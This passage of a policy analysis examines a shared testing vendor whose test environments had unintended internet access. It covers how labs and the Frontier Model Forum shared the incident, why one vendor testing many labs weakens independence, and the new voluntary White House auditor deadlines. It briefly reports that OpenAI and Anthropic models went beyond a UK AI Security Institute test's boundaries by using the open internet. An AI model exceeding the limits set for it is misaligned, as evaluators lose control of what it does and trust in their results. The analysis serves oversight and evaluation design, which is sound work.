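But the review also missed an incident. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that its automated search had skipped a set of records from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found the records in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

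It might also have been worth sharing that Anthropic's instructions had set no limits on where its models could look for the hidden information. On July 25, the day after Anthropic found its incidents, the UK AI Security Institute started a separate test with internet access deliberately switched on. The institute had named some systems as off limits but had not explained how the models could use the open internet. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond the test's boundaries. The institute detected this on July 28 and told OpenAI on August 3. An immediate warning from Anthropic might have led the institute to write clearer instructions, but the institute would have had only a day to do so.

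Earlier public statements from Meta and Google would probably have made less difference to other developers, because Anthropic had explained the main cause on July 30 and Irregular reports that it had fixed the problem by then. But they would have shown sooner that the problem affected more than one company.

All four developers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, which had a working channel for sharing. But in the accounts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Irregular, warnings passed through the vendor or public posts. A fault in a vendor's test environment may not clearly fit any of the forum's three categories, since it is neither a weakness in a model nor a threat from outside. Irregular now calls for clearer ways for organisations to coordinate, including agreeing in advance how to share records of what models did. OpenAI plans clearer procedures for notifying others of incidents.

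### What a common vendor does to independence

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) gives "robust methodological independence" as one possible benefit of outside assessments. When four developers hire the same vendor, each can get a test that is independent of its own staff, but the four tests aren't independent of each other. In this case, all four had the same fault.

Suppose four developers' models share a dangerous weakness, and any one vendor has a 20 percent chance of missing it. If one vendor tests all four models in the same way, it finds the weakness in all of them or in none. If four equally good vendors each test one model independently, each developer still has a 20 percent chance of not learning about the weakness, unless the developers share their findings.

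| Testing arrangement | Chance a developer doesn't learn of the weakness if findings stay private | Chance if developers share findings |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor tests all four models in the same way | 20% | 20% |
| Four vendors search independently | 20% | 0.16% |

Red teams therefore gain the most when they search separately and share what they find. The last figure is too optimistic for real vendors, because they may use the same language models and techniques. But the comparison still shows why hiring four vendors achieves little if each reports only to its own customer.

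Sharing a vendor also has advantages, because the vendor can learn from tests of several models and knows which other customers to warn. If Anthropic had used a vendor with no other clients, the other three developers might have had to wait for its public post.

Developers may have few alternatives. Sundeep Bhimireddy, who runs the start-up Von AI, described Irregular as one of the few organisations able to do advanced security tests for model developers, and named METR and Apollo Research among the others (凤凰网科技, *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？*, 2026, a Chinese summary of CNBC reporting). Developers may therefore have to vary the scenarios or the people on each job instead. Irregular usually had only 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests, which would have left little time to design new scenarios for each customer.

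### The auditors due by December 31

The number of qualified firms may soon matter more. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers in October to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December it agreed deadlines with the six companies that had signed a voluntary accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

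Stan (2026) lists the AI labs' commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

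The listed commitments do not require the auditors to be independent of each other. All six companies could hire the same firm, or six firms that rely on one testing vendor. The White House published the deadlines on December 3, leaving the companies four weeks to choose an auditor, which may favour firms they already work with.

AEF-1 wouldn't necessarily stop evaluators from using the same tests. The conflict-of-interest practices that SecureBio describes under the standard mainly protect an evaluator from influence by the developer it is assessing. For example, SecureBio refuses funding that depends on its results and doesn't let developers control its work.

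Companies can share an auditor without narrowing the search for flaws if the auditor only checks how each company manages safety and the companies use different red teams. The risk of narrowing is greater if the auditor runs the tests itself or gives every company the same checklist. If the companies name their auditors and the testing vendors those auditors use, outsiders can see how many separate searches the six audits drew on.
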